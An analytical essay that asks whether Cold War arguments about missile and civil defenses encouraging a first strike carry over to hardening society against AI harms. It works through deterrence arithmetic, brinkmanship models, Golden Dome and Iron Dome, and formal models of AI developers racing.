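# Where arguments that nuclear defenses encourage attack fail for protection against AI

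## The nuclear argument and what protection against AI means

The emboldening argument is that protecting an actor from the consequences of a dangerous act makes that actor more likely to commit it. Its best-known use comes from the Cold War, when many strategists held that a country that could shoot down missiles or shelter its people from them would have less to fear from nuclear retaliation and so might be more willing to attack. The United States and the Soviet Union acted on related reasoning when they agreed, in the preamble to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), that limiting missile defenses would lower the risk of nuclear war.

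A similar worry now applies to artificial intelligence. If governments and firms secure their software, build up biological defenses and keep backup power ready, an attack or accident involving AI would do less damage, and the companies that build AI might respond by moving faster and testing less. The economist Philip Trammell, in *Notes on risk compensation* (2024), suggests that a training method that uses people's ratings to make AI more reliable may already have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable, and perhaps more dangerous, models. He does not measure this effect. His example also concerns work on the AI systems themselves, so applying it to protections outside them requires a further inference.

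Most people would readily call a better-defended hospital or power grid an improvement. Well-informed people declined to say the same of shelters and interceptors meant to protect against nuclear attack. Whether their reasons also apply to protection against AI depends on the assumptions behind them.

### Deterrence, strikes and shields

Deterring someone means preventing an act by changing what they expect to follow from it. Deterrence by punishment threatens to hurt whoever commits the act, while deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed.

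Nuclear strategy relied mainly on punishment. In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech, Robert McNamara (1967), then US Secretary of Defense, described the aim as being able to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker even after absorbing a surprise attack. He used "first strike" to mean a nuclear attack that aims to destroy the enemy's weapons before the enemy can use them. A second strike is retaliation with the weapons that survive. McNamara said that US forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and that 400 of them, delivered on the Soviet Union, would destroy over a third of its population and half of its industry. That level of destruction therefore required fewer than one in five of the alert weapons to survive and reach their targets.

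As long as both sides can retaliate after a nuclear attack, neither has much to gain from striking first. The economist Thomas Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, compared this standoff to an exchange of hostages, since each country's civilians are at risk if it attacks. He therefore concluded that weapons that can hurt civilians but cannot hit the enemy's nuclear forces may be the more stabilizing kind, because they give neither side an incentive to strike first.

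Defenses protect some of the people each side holds hostage. Missile defense destroys missiles or their warheads in flight. Civil defense uses shelters, evacuation plans and other measures to keep people alive and help the economy recover after an attack. Either can cause alarm even if it would work poorly against a full-scale attack. A missile defense that could stop a few hundred warheads would do little against thousands, but a state that had already destroyed most of its enemy's missiles on the ground would need it to stop only the rest.

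The reasoning can sound backwards. In June 1967, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, McNamara explained it to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, whom the National Security Archive (2021) describes as "bemused". Moscow has since adopted the argument. In the *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025), the two governments object to Golden Dome, a planned US missile defense system, and accuse some nuclear powers of preparing to strike first and then use their defenses against a "radically weakened retaliatory strike". Liang (2025), in *China, Russia Sharpen 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Critique*, reads this as an accusation that Washington is deliberately acquiring a first-strike capability. Beijing and Moscow renewed their objection in May 2026, The Standard reported in *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans*. Both governments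 have an interest in keeping their own missiles effective, so their complaint is better evidence that the argument is still used than that it is correct.

### The argument in four premises

Written out, the nuclear version of the argument depends on four premises:

1. Fear of retaliation holds the attacker back. A leader who could gain by striking refrains because the reply would cost more. For McNamara, the reply had to mean "the certainty of suicide" for the attacker's whole society.
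2. Protection lowers the loss that the attacker expects. Belief matters here as much as engineering: a leader who overrates the shelters will discount the reply even if the shelters would fail.
3. The attacker decides deliberately whether to strike, weighing the likely gain against the likely loss. A war that began with a faulty radar signal and no such weighing would fall outside the argument.
4. The rival sees the protection and reacts to it, for instance by building more missiles.

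Protection makes a state readier to attack if the state fears retaliation, expects to lose less once protected, and chooses deliberately whether to attack. The rival's reaction creates a separate danger. *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, from the University of Toronto Libraries, quotes McNamara's warning that a heavy American missile defense would push the Soviets to enlarge their offensive forces until they could "cancel out our defensive advantage". If they succeeded, the fear of retaliation would return in full, and the United States would be no more emboldened than before, though both countries would have paid for larger arsenals. The objections that defenses embolden their owner and that they feed an arms race therefore partly conflict, though both can hold while the rival is still catching up. A rival that feared losing its forces might also be tempted to use them early in a crisis.

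Supporters of defenses often accepted much of this. When Ronald Reagan proposed a national missile defense in March 1983, he granted that defenses paired with offensive weapons "can be viewed as fostering an aggressive policy" (Center for History and New Media, *President Reagan Proposes a Missile Defense System*). In the same decade, the Heritage Foundation's *The New Case for Civil Defense* used the emboldening argument to support building shelters. It warned that better Soviet protection could persuade the Kremlin that it would survive an American counterattack, and argued that the United States should match that protection.

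The US Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress, described two views of American civil defense in *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979). Some observers thought it would strengthen deterrence by making US retaliation more credible. Others thought a vigorous program would lead people to see nuclear war as "survivable" and so raise the risk of one. Both camps assumed that protection would make the United States more willing to fight, but they disagreed about whether that willingness would prevent a war or make one more likely.

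### Hardening society against AI

Developers can protect against AI by changing the system itself, for example by training it to refuse dangerous requests. *Hardening* here means changing the system's surroundings, as a society, so that a given AI capability does less harm. Guest and colleagues' *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) used the word for measures against deliberate misuse, such as repairing flaws in software, but it applies equally to protection from accidents.

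Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, give the most systematic account of such measures. They lay out a chain of events that leads to harm. Someone develops an AI capability; it spreads to users; a use occurs that could cause harm; an initial harm follows; and wider damage follows from that. Intervening at the first two steps changes what AI exists and who has it. Intervening at the last three is what they call adaptation, and it takes three forms, which an attack on a power grid can illustrate:

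- *Avoidance* makes the dangerous use less likely. Governments can agree to track and prosecute people who attack infrastructure.
- *Defence* makes the attempt less likely to succeed. Engineers can use AI tools to find and repair security flaws in the grid's software before an attacker exploits them.
- *Remedy* limits the damage once the attack has succeeded. Hospitals can keep backup power.

Bernardi and colleagues connect avoidance to military strategy. They liken making a harmful use harder to deterrence by denial, and a credible threat of penalties to deterrence by punishment. Older protections against nuclear attack also fit their categories, since an interceptor is a form of defence and a fallout shelter is mostly a remedy. Bernardi and colleagues offer their measures as illustrations and make no claim about how well each would work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026)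 describes current efforts to build resilience against AI as "uneven and largely untested".

The framework defines adaptation as reducing harm while "holding fixed which AI capabilities are created and how they diffuse". This is a sensible way to separate the two kinds of protection. But if the emboldening argument is right, capabilities and their diffusion may not stay fixed in practice, because a developer that sees society is better protected may build or release something it would otherwise have held back.

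Bernardi and colleagues come close to describing this response, and they count it as a benefit. They argue that adaptation could let society enjoy more of the advantages of openly released models while reducing the harms. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how a company might make this argument formally. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable. A developer could use one to argue that its models make society more robust and are therefore safe on net, even if some people misuse them. That argument may be sound. More release does not mean more total harm if the protection outweighs the added exposure, and the emboldening argument becomes a serious objection to hardening only where the added exposure cancels most or all of the gain.

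### Who is protected and who is emboldened

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. In a developer race, each AI developer gains by reaching a capability before its rivals. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that developers in such a race who would prefer to be careful may still deploy early or evaluate less because they expect competitors to do so. The paper adds that this does not always happen, since liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable products can encourage caution.

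Risk compensation means taking more risk because one is better protected, which offsets some or all of the protection. Trammell's standard example is the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 claim that American drivers largely compensated for safer cars by driving more dangerously. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay by a co-author of the adaptation framework, presents American road safety as a success story. Deaths began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing, and the essay credits seatbelts, airbags, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving. Both accounts can be partly right, because more dangerous driving can offset some of a safety gain without offsetting all of it.

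| Role | Nuclear case | AI case |
|---|---|---|
| Who threatens | An enemy state able to retaliate | A misaligned AI system, a person who misuses AI, or nobody in particular if the harm is an accident |
| Who is protected | The state that builds the defenses | The public, along with the services it relies on |
| Who might be emboldened | The same state | AI developers in a race, and perhaps the governments behind them |
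| What event is feared | A deliberate first strike | A catastrophe caused by an AI system |

In the nuclear argument, defenses protect and embolden the same state. Its leaders know that retaliation would hit their own cities, so every shelter and interceptor directly affects their decision whether to attack. With AI, hardening protects hospitals, banks and the public at large, but the decision to train or release a system lies with a company that may bear only a small share of any disaster. If that company never gave much weight to harm to other people, reducing the harm changes its decision little, and society keeps nearly all of the protection. But if it feared lawsuits, new regulation or public anger, hardening could make it less cautious, since fewer disasters would mean fewer lawsuits.

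The two parties are only partly separate. A catastrophe that threatened everyone would also threaten the developer's staff. A government might also make its own country more resilient while backing its own AI firms. RAND, an American research institute, suggests that the ability to manage AI risks could become a strategic advantage for a firm or a nation. A government that came to see resilience mainly as a strategic advantage would be much more like a Cold War state with nuclear defenses than a private company is.

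The source of the threat also differs. A nuclear power fears retaliation that another government would choose to inflict. Bernardi and colleagues point out that a loss of control over AI need not involve a user, let alone an enemy who decides to retaliate. The developer may also have built the system that everyone else needs protection from.

### What a nuclear analogy can carry

Writers on AI governance often borrow from nuclear history. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from it. Her main finding is that most uses of the analogy do not require AI and nuclear weapons to be closely alike. Some researchers borrow concepts, as in the proposal that states could deter one another's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. Others look for cautionary lessons. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 proposal to place atomic energy under international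 control, failed in part because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and some scholars expect rivals to resist similar arrangements for AI. Still others cite the boldness of such early plans to make ambitious proposals for AI respectable.

Copying a nuclear policy directly is more demanding, because the differences between nuclear weapons and AI matter here. Hatz notes that software is intangible, AI progresses quickly, private companies lead its development, it is hard to verify what anyone has built, and there is no shared view of the danger like the one the bombing of Hiroshima produced. She also relays warnings that history offers no direct counterfactuals, that the nuclear age is a single case, and that the surviving record may be biased. She selected works that derive lessons for AI from nuclear history, so her sample probably over-represents people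 who already found the comparison useful, a possibility she does not dwell on.

One work in her review bears directly on emboldening. Stafford and colleagues (2022) modeled a technology race by combining features of nuclear rivalry and patent competition. They found that investing in safety can raise overall risk, because it encourages faster deployment of less mature systems. They built the race into the model from the start instead of assuming that AI developers behave like nuclear powers.

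The emboldening argument is one of the more demanding uses of the nuclear comparison because it predicts what people will do, and a shared vocabulary with nuclear strategy doesn't support that prediction. It applies to AI only if fear of harm is now holding developers back, hardening lowers the loss they expect, they choose their level of risk deliberately, and their rivals notice the protection and respond to it. These premises may not hold. When a reader of *Notes on risk compensation* objected in 2024 that AI companies were showing little restraint for safety work to undo, Trammell largely agreed, though he expected this could change as systems became more powerful and dangerous. If any premise fails, expecting hardening to backfire requires a different argument, such as risk compensation, with its own evidence.

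## How defenses were thought to encourage a nuclear first strike, and what the record shows

One inequality captures the core of the nuclear argument. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, derives it as a contrast to a model of the race to build advanced AI. A leader is deciding whether to launch a first strike, which costs I to carry out. With probability π the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before the enemy can use them, and the leader wins a prize worth V. If the strike fails, retaliation does damage D. On average, striking is worth

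πV − (1 − π)D − I

Tan treats holding back as worth zero, because a leader who waits keeps what the country already has. Striking is then the better choice when

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose a strike has an 80 percent chance of disarming the enemy, costs 1 to carry out, and brings retaliation that does 100 in damage if it fails. The expected damage is 20, and adding the cost of the strike gives 21. Because the strike wins the prize only 80 percent of the time, a leader would start a war only for a prize worth more than 21 divided by 0.8, or 26.25. If a defense halves the damage from retaliation, the expected damage falls to 10 and the threshold to 13.75. The leader would now go to war for a prize worth between 13.75 and 26.25, but wouldn't have done so without the defense. The units are arbitrary, but as long as the strike might fail, reducing the damage from retaliation lowers the threshold.

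The chance of disarming the enemy matters even more than the defense. With only a 10 percent chance of success, the threshold for a strike would be 910. Halving the damage would lower it to 460, still more than seventeen times the threshold of the undefended leader in the first example. Protection is therefore most dangerous when the state that has it can already destroy most of its enemy's weapons on the ground.

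This is why strategists cared whether a defense protected cities or weapons. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) compared defending Chicago with defending American missiles and bombers. He found an even chance of saving Chicago from a very large bomb discouraging, but thought a defense that saved a large fraction of the striking force could be more than enough to guarantee prohibitive damage to the Soviet Union in retaliation. Defending weapons lowers the enemy's π and makes an attack less tempting, while defending cities lowers the defender's D.

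Deaile, who directs a US Air Force program in deterrence studies, reports in *Missile Defense Reimagined* that Schelling distrusted civil defense because it might tempt a nation to think it could absorb a retaliatory strike. Deaile's source is a history by Keith Payne, an advocate of missile defense, so this is a second-hand account of Schelling's view by someone on the other side of the debate.

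The inequality also assumes that waiting is safe. If a leader expects to lose W by waiting, perhaps because the enemy may attack first, the threshold becomes (I + (1 − π)D − W) / π. In the undefended example, a 10 percent chance of an attack that causes a loss of 100 makes W equal to 10. The threshold then falls from 26.25 to 13.75, the same drop as when a defense halved the damage. A leader who expected to lose more than 21 by waiting would strike even with no prize to gain. Tan's model of the AI race does not assume that waiting is safe, and this changes its conclusions about deterrence.

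### Why a leaky defense alarms the other side

The inequality treats retaliation as all or nothing, but a first strike would probably destroy some of the enemy's weapons and miss others. That makes an imperfect defense more useful to a country that attacks first. For example, a country might have interceptors that can stop 200 warheads, and an enemy with 2,000. If the enemy attacks first with all of them, the interceptors stop a tenth and 1,800 get through. If the country attacks first and destroys 1,750 warheads on the ground, the enemy can retaliate with only 250. The interceptors stop four-fifths of those, and 50 get through. Fifty nuclear explosions would still be a catastrophe, but a leader comparing them with 1,800 might see a reason to attack first.

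In *Star Wars* (1986), a published debate about Reagan's missile defense plan, William Phillips asked why a shield's imperfection should count against having it, so long as the United States could still retaliate. John Pike, a critic of the plan, answered that this combination was the problem, because if both sides had imperfect defenses, whichever struck first could significantly limit the damage from retaliation. Lionel Abel could not see how two equal defenses would produce an unequal result. Schelling had argued a generation earlier that a balance is stable only if neither side can destroy the other's ability to shoot back, and that equality is not enough. Two gunfighters in a Western have equal weapons, but each has an advantage if he draws first.

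In the same debate, the physicist George Chapline said he knew of no rigorous argument for the case where only one side had a leaky defense. The arithmetic above covers that case, but only because it assumes that a first strike can destroy 1,750 of 2,000 warheads. A leaky defense encourages a first strike only if the attacker can also destroy most of the other side's weapons on the ground. If 1,000 of the warheads were on submarines that the attacker couldn't find, at least 800 would get past the interceptors, and the defense would do little to encourage an attack.

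### The fear of being struck first

A rival may worry that the defended side is preparing to attack, which gives the rival a motive to attack first. Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) compares the two sides to a householder and a burglar who meet at night, both armed. Both would be content for the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

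In Schelling's simplest model, each side has a known chance of attacking without good reason, through error or irrationality. Each side's fear of the other then either leaves both sides' choices unchanged or leads both to attack. A small chance of attack does not grow gradually as each side worries about the other's worries.

A small example shows how a defense can make a leader strike first at a lower perceived risk of attack. Suppose peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a war that both start at once 0, and being surprised −0.5. A leader who thinks the rival will attack with probability p can expect 1 − 1.5p from holding back and 0.5(1 − p) from attacking, so holding back is better until p reaches one half. Suppose a leaky defense then raises the value of a surprise attack to 0.9, because it can handle the weakened retaliation, but does almost nothing for a country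 that is itself surprised. The leader will now attack once p passes one in six. The rival can work this out and will also attack, because a war that both start is better for it than being surprised.

States can't rely on each other's promises of good behavior, because no one can enforce them. Jervis begins *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* with this problem. Without an international authority, even states that are content with the status quo can be unable to reach goals they share. Cooperation benefits a state if others cooperate but may be disastrous if they don't. A government that builds a shield purely for protection cannot easily prove its intent, so its rival has to plan for what the shield could do.

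Schelling's remedy was to make each side's weapons able to survive an attack. This would remove the advantage of striking first and spare both sides from having to react quickly to what might be a false alarm.

### The danger of an unfinished defense

A defense takes years to build, and during that time it gives its owner little protection and the rival plenty of warning. According to Deaile, Bernard Brodie, an early theorist of nuclear deterrence, saw a danger that the rival might decide its only chance to overcome the defense was to attack before the defense was ready. In terms of the strike condition, the rival expects to lose a little by waiting this year and much more by waiting until the defense is complete, so if it is ever going to fight, it would rather fight now.

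That reasoning supports the common claim that the period before completion is the most dangerous, but only if an early strike would accomplish something, a condition that people who make the claim often leave out. Suppose retaliation would do damage of 100 and a strike had a 10 percent chance of disarming the builder. A rival with no prize to win by striking would then need to expect a loss of more than 91 from waiting before it struck. A rival that faces hidden submarines also has less drastic options, such as building more missiles or threatening the satellites and radars that the defense depends on.

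Deaile suggests that the United States could avoid provoking an early attack by revealing space-based interceptors only once they are working and irreversible. He also points out that satellites follow predictable paths and that rivals would notice any major deployment immediately. These claims conflict for a system that might need thousands of interceptors in orbit, because rivals would notice the deployment before the system was working. Secrecy could also do harm, since a rival that suspects a hidden program may assume the worst about it.

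### More risk without a decision to attack

Partial protection can raise the danger of nuclear war even if nobody plans a first strike. In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, Powell (2003) models a crisis between the United States and a small nuclear state. He builds on Schelling's account of brinkmanship, in which neither side can credibly threaten an attack that would lead to its own destruction, but either can let the crisis grow more dangerous in the hope that the other backs down. The longer the crisis lasts, the greater the chance that it gets out of control.

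Powell defines a state's resolve as the largest risk of a nuclear strike that it would accept in order to prevail. If prevailing is worth w, backing down costs s and a nuclear strike costs d, then resolve is

R = (w + s) / (w + (1 − e)d)

where e is the effectiveness of the state's missile defense, from 0 for a useless system to 1 for a perfect one. Take a dispute in which prevailing is worth 10, backing down costs nothing and a nuclear strike would cost 90. Without defenses, the state would run a risk of up to 10 percent. A defense that is 50 percent effective raises this to about 18 percent, and one that is 90 percent effective raises it to about 53 percent.

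The danger of a crisis depends on how the two sides' resolve compares, so more resolve on one side can raise or lower the danger. When one side is clearly more resolute, the other gives way early and neither runs much risk. Against a very determined small state, an undefended United States would give way. As its defenses improve, its resolve approaches its opponent's, and each side begins to think it can outlast the other, so the crisis lasts longer and the risk rises. The risk starts to fall only when the defenses become extremely good and the United States is clearly the more resolute side.

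In Powell's calculations, the defense has to be almost flawless before the chance of a nuclear attack drops below what it would be with no defense. As the defense improves, the chance that a weapon lands on the United States also rises at first, even though the defense stops some of the attack. The American system at the time was reportedly designed to be 95 percent effective against a small attack. William Perry, a former Secretary of Defense, expected it to reach 80 to 90 percent on the test range within a few years and to do much worse in combat.

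Powell calls his numbers suggestive, and they depend on how determined the opponent is. His missile defense calculations assume that the United States was 90 percent confident that the other state would accept at least a 10 percent risk. If the opponent were less determined, better defenses would start to reduce the danger sooner. Bania, extending the brinkmanship approach, also concludes that national missile defenses tend to be destabilizing. He treats area defenses separately, so this finding does not cover every kind of defense.

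Two features of Powell's model matter beyond missile defense. First, a government that judges its defenses perfectly will still press harder, and by its own valuation it will be better off because it gets its way more often. The extra danger therefore doesn't depend on overrating the defenses, a mistake that worried the security scholars Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter. Second, leaders choose how much risk to run but never choose nuclear war, which starts through an accident or a misunderstanding. This resembles an AI developer's position more closely than a deliberate first strike does, because the developer decides how much testing to do but doesn't decide to cause a catastrophe.

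### The case for building defenses anyway

Supporters of defense replied that deterrence might fail. The Heritage Foundation's *Basing Deterrence on Strategic Defense* argued that a country relying only on retaliation would then have no protection. This argument treats defenses as insurance. It is strongest for wars that start without anyone weighing the decision, including those that might follow an accidental launch. It is weaker if having defenses leads a country to take more risks.

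In a 1983 paper reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2023), Herman Kahn, a strategist who wrote at length about surviving nuclear war, sketched a form of arms control that would limit offensive weapons but let each side defend itself as well as it could. He thought it would be strange if defenses were always destabilizing. He also doubted that holding one's own civilians hostage was as moral or prudent as many people seemed to think. He acknowledged that ancient kings exchanged family members as hostages, but thought the practice looked bad even then.

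Kahn's scheme avoids part of the first-strike problem. If a treaty keeps each side's offensive forces too small to destroy most of the other's weapons, better defenses create little temptation to strike first. The treaty would be hard to keep, though, because the cheapest response to the other side's defenses may be to build more missiles.

A small attack is also much easier to defend against than a large one. If an enemy has only a handful of missiles, a defense can work without a first strike to reduce their number. It can deter such an attack by denial, meaning by making it likely to fail, and *Between Ace and Deuce*, an Air & Space Forces Magazine article on nuclear strategy, adds that defenses complicate an enemy's choice of targets. This is the official rationale for the present American system. According to Deaile, the United States keeps 40 ground-based interceptors in Alaska and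 four in California, which is enough to help against North Korea but far too few to stop a full attack by Russia or China. Deaile thinks the small number is stabilizing because everyone knows it.

The remaining argument concerns American allies. The United States has promised to defend countries such as South Korea, possibly with nuclear weapons, but an enemy might doubt that the United States would risk its own cities for them. Donald Rumsfeld, Secretary of Defense under George W. Bush, warned that hostile states could use nuclear blackmail to stop the United States from resisting aggression. Walter Slocombe, a senior official in the Clinton administration, had made a similar case. Deaile considers reassuring allies the largest benefit of a new missile shield, and he cites polls in which most South Koreans favored bringing back American nuclear weapons or developing their own.

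Like the older case for civil defense, this argument counts a greater American willingness to fight as an advantage. Defenses prevent a war if the enemy believes in that willingness and backs down, but if the enemy doubts it or is just as determined, the result may be the longer and more dangerous crisis in Powell's model. Powell finds that defenses would give the United States only modestly more freedom of action unless they were very good. Even very good defenses would generally not free it to overthrow the government of a nuclear-armed state, because a regime fighting for its survival would accept more risk than the United States would.

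### Arms buildups and the ABM Treaty

The clearest evidence of how rivals respond to defenses comes from the 1960s. *The motivations and unintended consequences of the US pursuit of missile defense* (Sankaran, 2025) describes how the Pentagon planned its nuclear forces against a Soviet missile defense stronger than even the high-end estimates of American intelligence. McNamara said in 1967 that the evidence made little difference, because planners had to assume that a limited defense could become highly capable. The Defense Department had judged that destroying 20 percent of the Soviet Union's population and half of its industry would be enough to deter an attack. By the end of the decade, the United States could destroy half of the population and 80 percent of the industry.

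The United States also put several warheads on each missile and gave each warhead its own target. John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, told senators in 1968 that the purpose was to stay ahead of whatever defenses the Soviet Union might build. Those defenses were probably not the only reason, since Foster was justifying an expensive program to the people who paid for it, and extra warheads had other uses. Still, the episode shows that a modest defense, or even the prospect of one, can give a rival's planners a reason to expand their arsenal.

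The expansion did not necessarily make war more likely. Schelling worked through a case in which the United States needs 100 missiles to survive an attack and each Soviet missile has an even chance of destroying one American missile. If the United States has 200 missiles, the Soviet Union must fire just over 200 to leave fewer than 100. If it has 400, the Soviet Union must fire more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. A country that responds to a rival's defenses by building more separate missiles therefore makes a first strike against it less attractive. Putting several warheads on each missile may instead make a first strike more attractive, because a single hit destroys all of them.

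The ABM Treaty of 1972 was meant to prevent this competition. It banned nationwide missile defenses and allowed each country two small defended areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. The United States withdrew in 2002, and that December Bush ordered the deployment of a national missile defense. Sankaran reports that the United States has spent more than $67 billion since 2001 on the ground-based system, which he says is meant to stop a limited attack.

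American governments have repeatedly said that this system poses no threat to Russian or Chinese retaliation. Sankaran argues that the technology has advanced beyond what those assurances described. When Russian officials worried that an interceptor called the SM-3 might be able to hit intercontinental missiles, American officials ridiculed the idea, but the United States later scheduled tests of the interceptor against such a target. In 2011 the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, predicted a new arms race unless the two sides agreed on limits, and in 2016 Vladimir Putin said that Russia would answer with new offensive weapons. Chinese officials objected the same year when the United States decided to place a shorter-range defense system in South Korea. These statements show that defenses create political conflict. They are weaker evidence of what Russia or China would have built without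 American defenses, because a government that wants new missiles for other reasons benefits from blaming its rival's defenses.

### Golden Dome

Golden Dome, the planned missile shield that China and Russia objected to in 2025 and 2026, is far more ambitious. Donald Trump ordered work on it in January 2025, and Deaile cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that it would cost more than $542 billion. Its designers want to stop hypersonic weapons, cruise missiles and drones as well as ballistic missiles, and part of the system may be in orbit. The defense analyst Todd Harrison estimated that reliably shooting down one missile soon after launch would take about 950 interceptors in space, because most would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any given moment. By that estimate, ten missiles launched together would require roughly 9,500.

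China already has about 400 intercontinental missiles, and Russia has more than 500 missiles on land and at sea that could reach the United States. Given these numbers, both countries could restore their ability to retaliate for much less than the United States would spend to take it away. They are therefore likely to respond to Golden Dome by building more weapons, but that response will be hard to measure. The Chinese figure comes from a Pentagon report of December 2024, a month before Trump ordered Golden Dome, so the program cannot have caused the buildup to that point. Earlier American defenses may have contributed, as may many other things.

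The plan also puts the United States in the supposedly dangerous period before a defense is complete. If a rival's fear of losing its chance to strike were enough to start a war, these years would be worrying. Russia has less reason to feel this pressure because its arsenal is large and varied and the defense is so difficult to build.

### Iron Dome and the pressure to retaliate

Israel's experience suggests one way defenses might calm a conflict. Iron Dome, the lowest layer of Israel's defenses, stops short-range rockets with a claimed success rate of about 96 percent, and higher layers deal with larger missiles. When Iran launched about 170 drones, 120 ballistic missiles and 30 cruise missiles in April 2024, Israel's defenses, with help from American fighter aircraft, stopped nearly 99 percent of them. An attack that might have killed hundreds of people did limited damage, so the Israeli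 government had more room to keep its response small. Its reported strike on Iran six days later was narrow.

This suggests an effect that the first-strike argument leaves out. Protection may make a leader readier to attack, but it can also prevent casualties that would lead the public to demand revenge. One restrained reply doesn't show which effect is stronger, and American pressure could also explain the restraint. In June 2025, Israel started a much larger war by striking Iran, and perhaps its defenses made that decision easier. A larger share of the Iranian missiles that followed got through than in 2024, as the reported interception rate fell to 90 percent or lower.

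The stakes also differed, because Israel could carry on after the tragedy of a few missed rockets, while a few missed nuclear warheads would destroy cities. A government that expects even a small leak to be catastrophic has less reason to feel safe behind a shield, so a nuclear shield would probably change a leader's behavior less than Iron Dome did, in either direction.

### A record without a first strike

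Governments have responded to defenses with larger arsenals, new warheads, treaties and threats, but no country has used nuclear weapons since 1945. The record therefore can't show whether countries that built more protection were more likely to launch a nuclear first strike, as the emboldening argument implies.

The long peace may mean that the ABM Treaty removed a real danger, or that no American or Soviet leader would have attacked, regardless of their country's defenses. Neither country ever built a defense that would have greatly reduced the damage from a full retaliatory strike, and both had weapons that could survive an attack, so probably neither came close to the threshold for striking. The political scientist Richard Betts, whom Powell cites, warns that hindsight can mislead, because confidence in deterrence rests largely on the calmer decades after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962,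 and the years before it were much less reassuring.

The best-supported claim in the case against nuclear defenses is therefore that a rival who feels threatened by a shield will try to defeat it. The rival can do so only if it notices the shield and can build something to overcome it. The claim that protection makes its owner more willing to start a catastrophe rests mainly on models such as Tan's and Powell's. Critics of hardening need this second claim to apply the argument to AI developers.

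## Formal models of whether smaller catastrophes make AI developers race harder

Economists can use formal models to study whether protection would embolden AI developers. They specify what each developer gains by moving fast and what it loses in a catastrophe, then make the catastrophe smaller or less likely and work out whether the developer speeds up. Such models published in 2025 and 2026 give different answers. In Tan's model, the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the race. In others, less danger can lead firms to race when they would otherwise have held back. The results differ mostly because the models make different assumptions about what a rival will do when a developer slows down.

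In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman developed an influential model in which teams each choose how much safety to give up for speed. Abraham, Kavner and Moon write in a 2025 RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, that the model examines how the teams' research ability, hostility toward each other and information affect the risk of disaster, but leaves out the players' reasons for investing in the race. Those reasons matter for hardening because a developer that expects less harm may find the race more attractive.

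### A race in which the catastrophe cancels out

Tan imagines two players, such as the United States and China, each trying to be the first to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work people can. V, I and D again stand for the prize, the cost of acting and the damage, but π is now the chance that the AI is aligned, the opposite of misaligned, and S is the share of the prize that goes to whoever comes second. The first player to deploy, the leader, can expect

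(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the other player, the follower, can expect

SπV − (1 − π)D

A misaligned AGI would harm both players equally, so the expected damage, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines. A player comparing the two can cross it out. As long as the follower gets less than half of the prize, leading is then better when

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

If the chance of alignment is 80 percent, the cost is 1 and the follower gets nothing, the threshold is 1.25. It stays at 1.25 whether the damage D is 50, 100 or a million, so halving the damage through hardening does not speed up this race.

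For example, if the prize is worth 10 and a catastrophe would do damage of 100, the leader can expect to lose 13 and the follower 20, so leading is better by 7. If hardening halves the damage, the expected losses fall to 3 and 10. Leading is still better by 7, so the player deploys in both cases.

With the same numbers, the threshold for a nuclear first strike is 26.25, because Tan treats a nuclear leader who holds back as safe. In the AI race, a player who holds back still faces an expected loss of 20, because the rival will deploy an AI that is just as likely to be misaligned.

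Tan calls the range between 1.25 and 26.25 the "suicide region" because a player whose prize falls within it will deploy despite expecting to lose overall. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result for firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms in the model race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

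Hardening looks very good in Tan's basic model. Halving the damage makes the race no faster and lowers the top of the suicide region from 26.25 to 13.75. It also brings the players' behavior closer to their joint interest. Someone who counted the damage to both players would deploy only for a prize worth more than 51.25, and hardening lowers that threshold to 26.25.

The same cancellation suggests that fear will not slow the race. Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, would not deter the players because the winner would still take everything. If developers ignore the size of the catastrophe, they will race at the same speed whether it looks worse or milder.

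Tan gets this result by assuming that if a player waits, the rival will deploy, and no more safely than the player would have. In his model, more time for safety research makes alignment more likely, but he compares leading with following at a single moment, so a player can't slow the race down and use the extra time to make the AI safer.

### Where a smaller catastrophe changes the decision

The damage cancels out only if a developer expects to lose the same amount whether it or its rival goes first. Tan's variations on the model show what can happen when those losses differ.

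In the simplest case, a developer has no rival. It can wait safely, so the emboldening argument applies as it did to a nuclear first strike, and halving the damage lowers the developer's threshold from 26.25 to 13.75.

A race could come to resemble this case. Tan suggests that if reliable monitoring showed that a rival was far from being able to deploy, the leader could ignore the competition and weigh the expected benefit against the expected damage. An agreement to share the prize equally would have a similar effect, because nobody would gain by being first. With an equal split, Tan's formula gives a developer making that comparison a threshold of 52.5, and halving the damage lowers it to 27.5. Policies that reduce the pressure to race can therefore make developers sensitive to the size of the catastrophe again. This is little reason to avoid such policies, because a lone developer in a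 hardened society still needs a prize eleven times as large as the one that tempts two racing developers.

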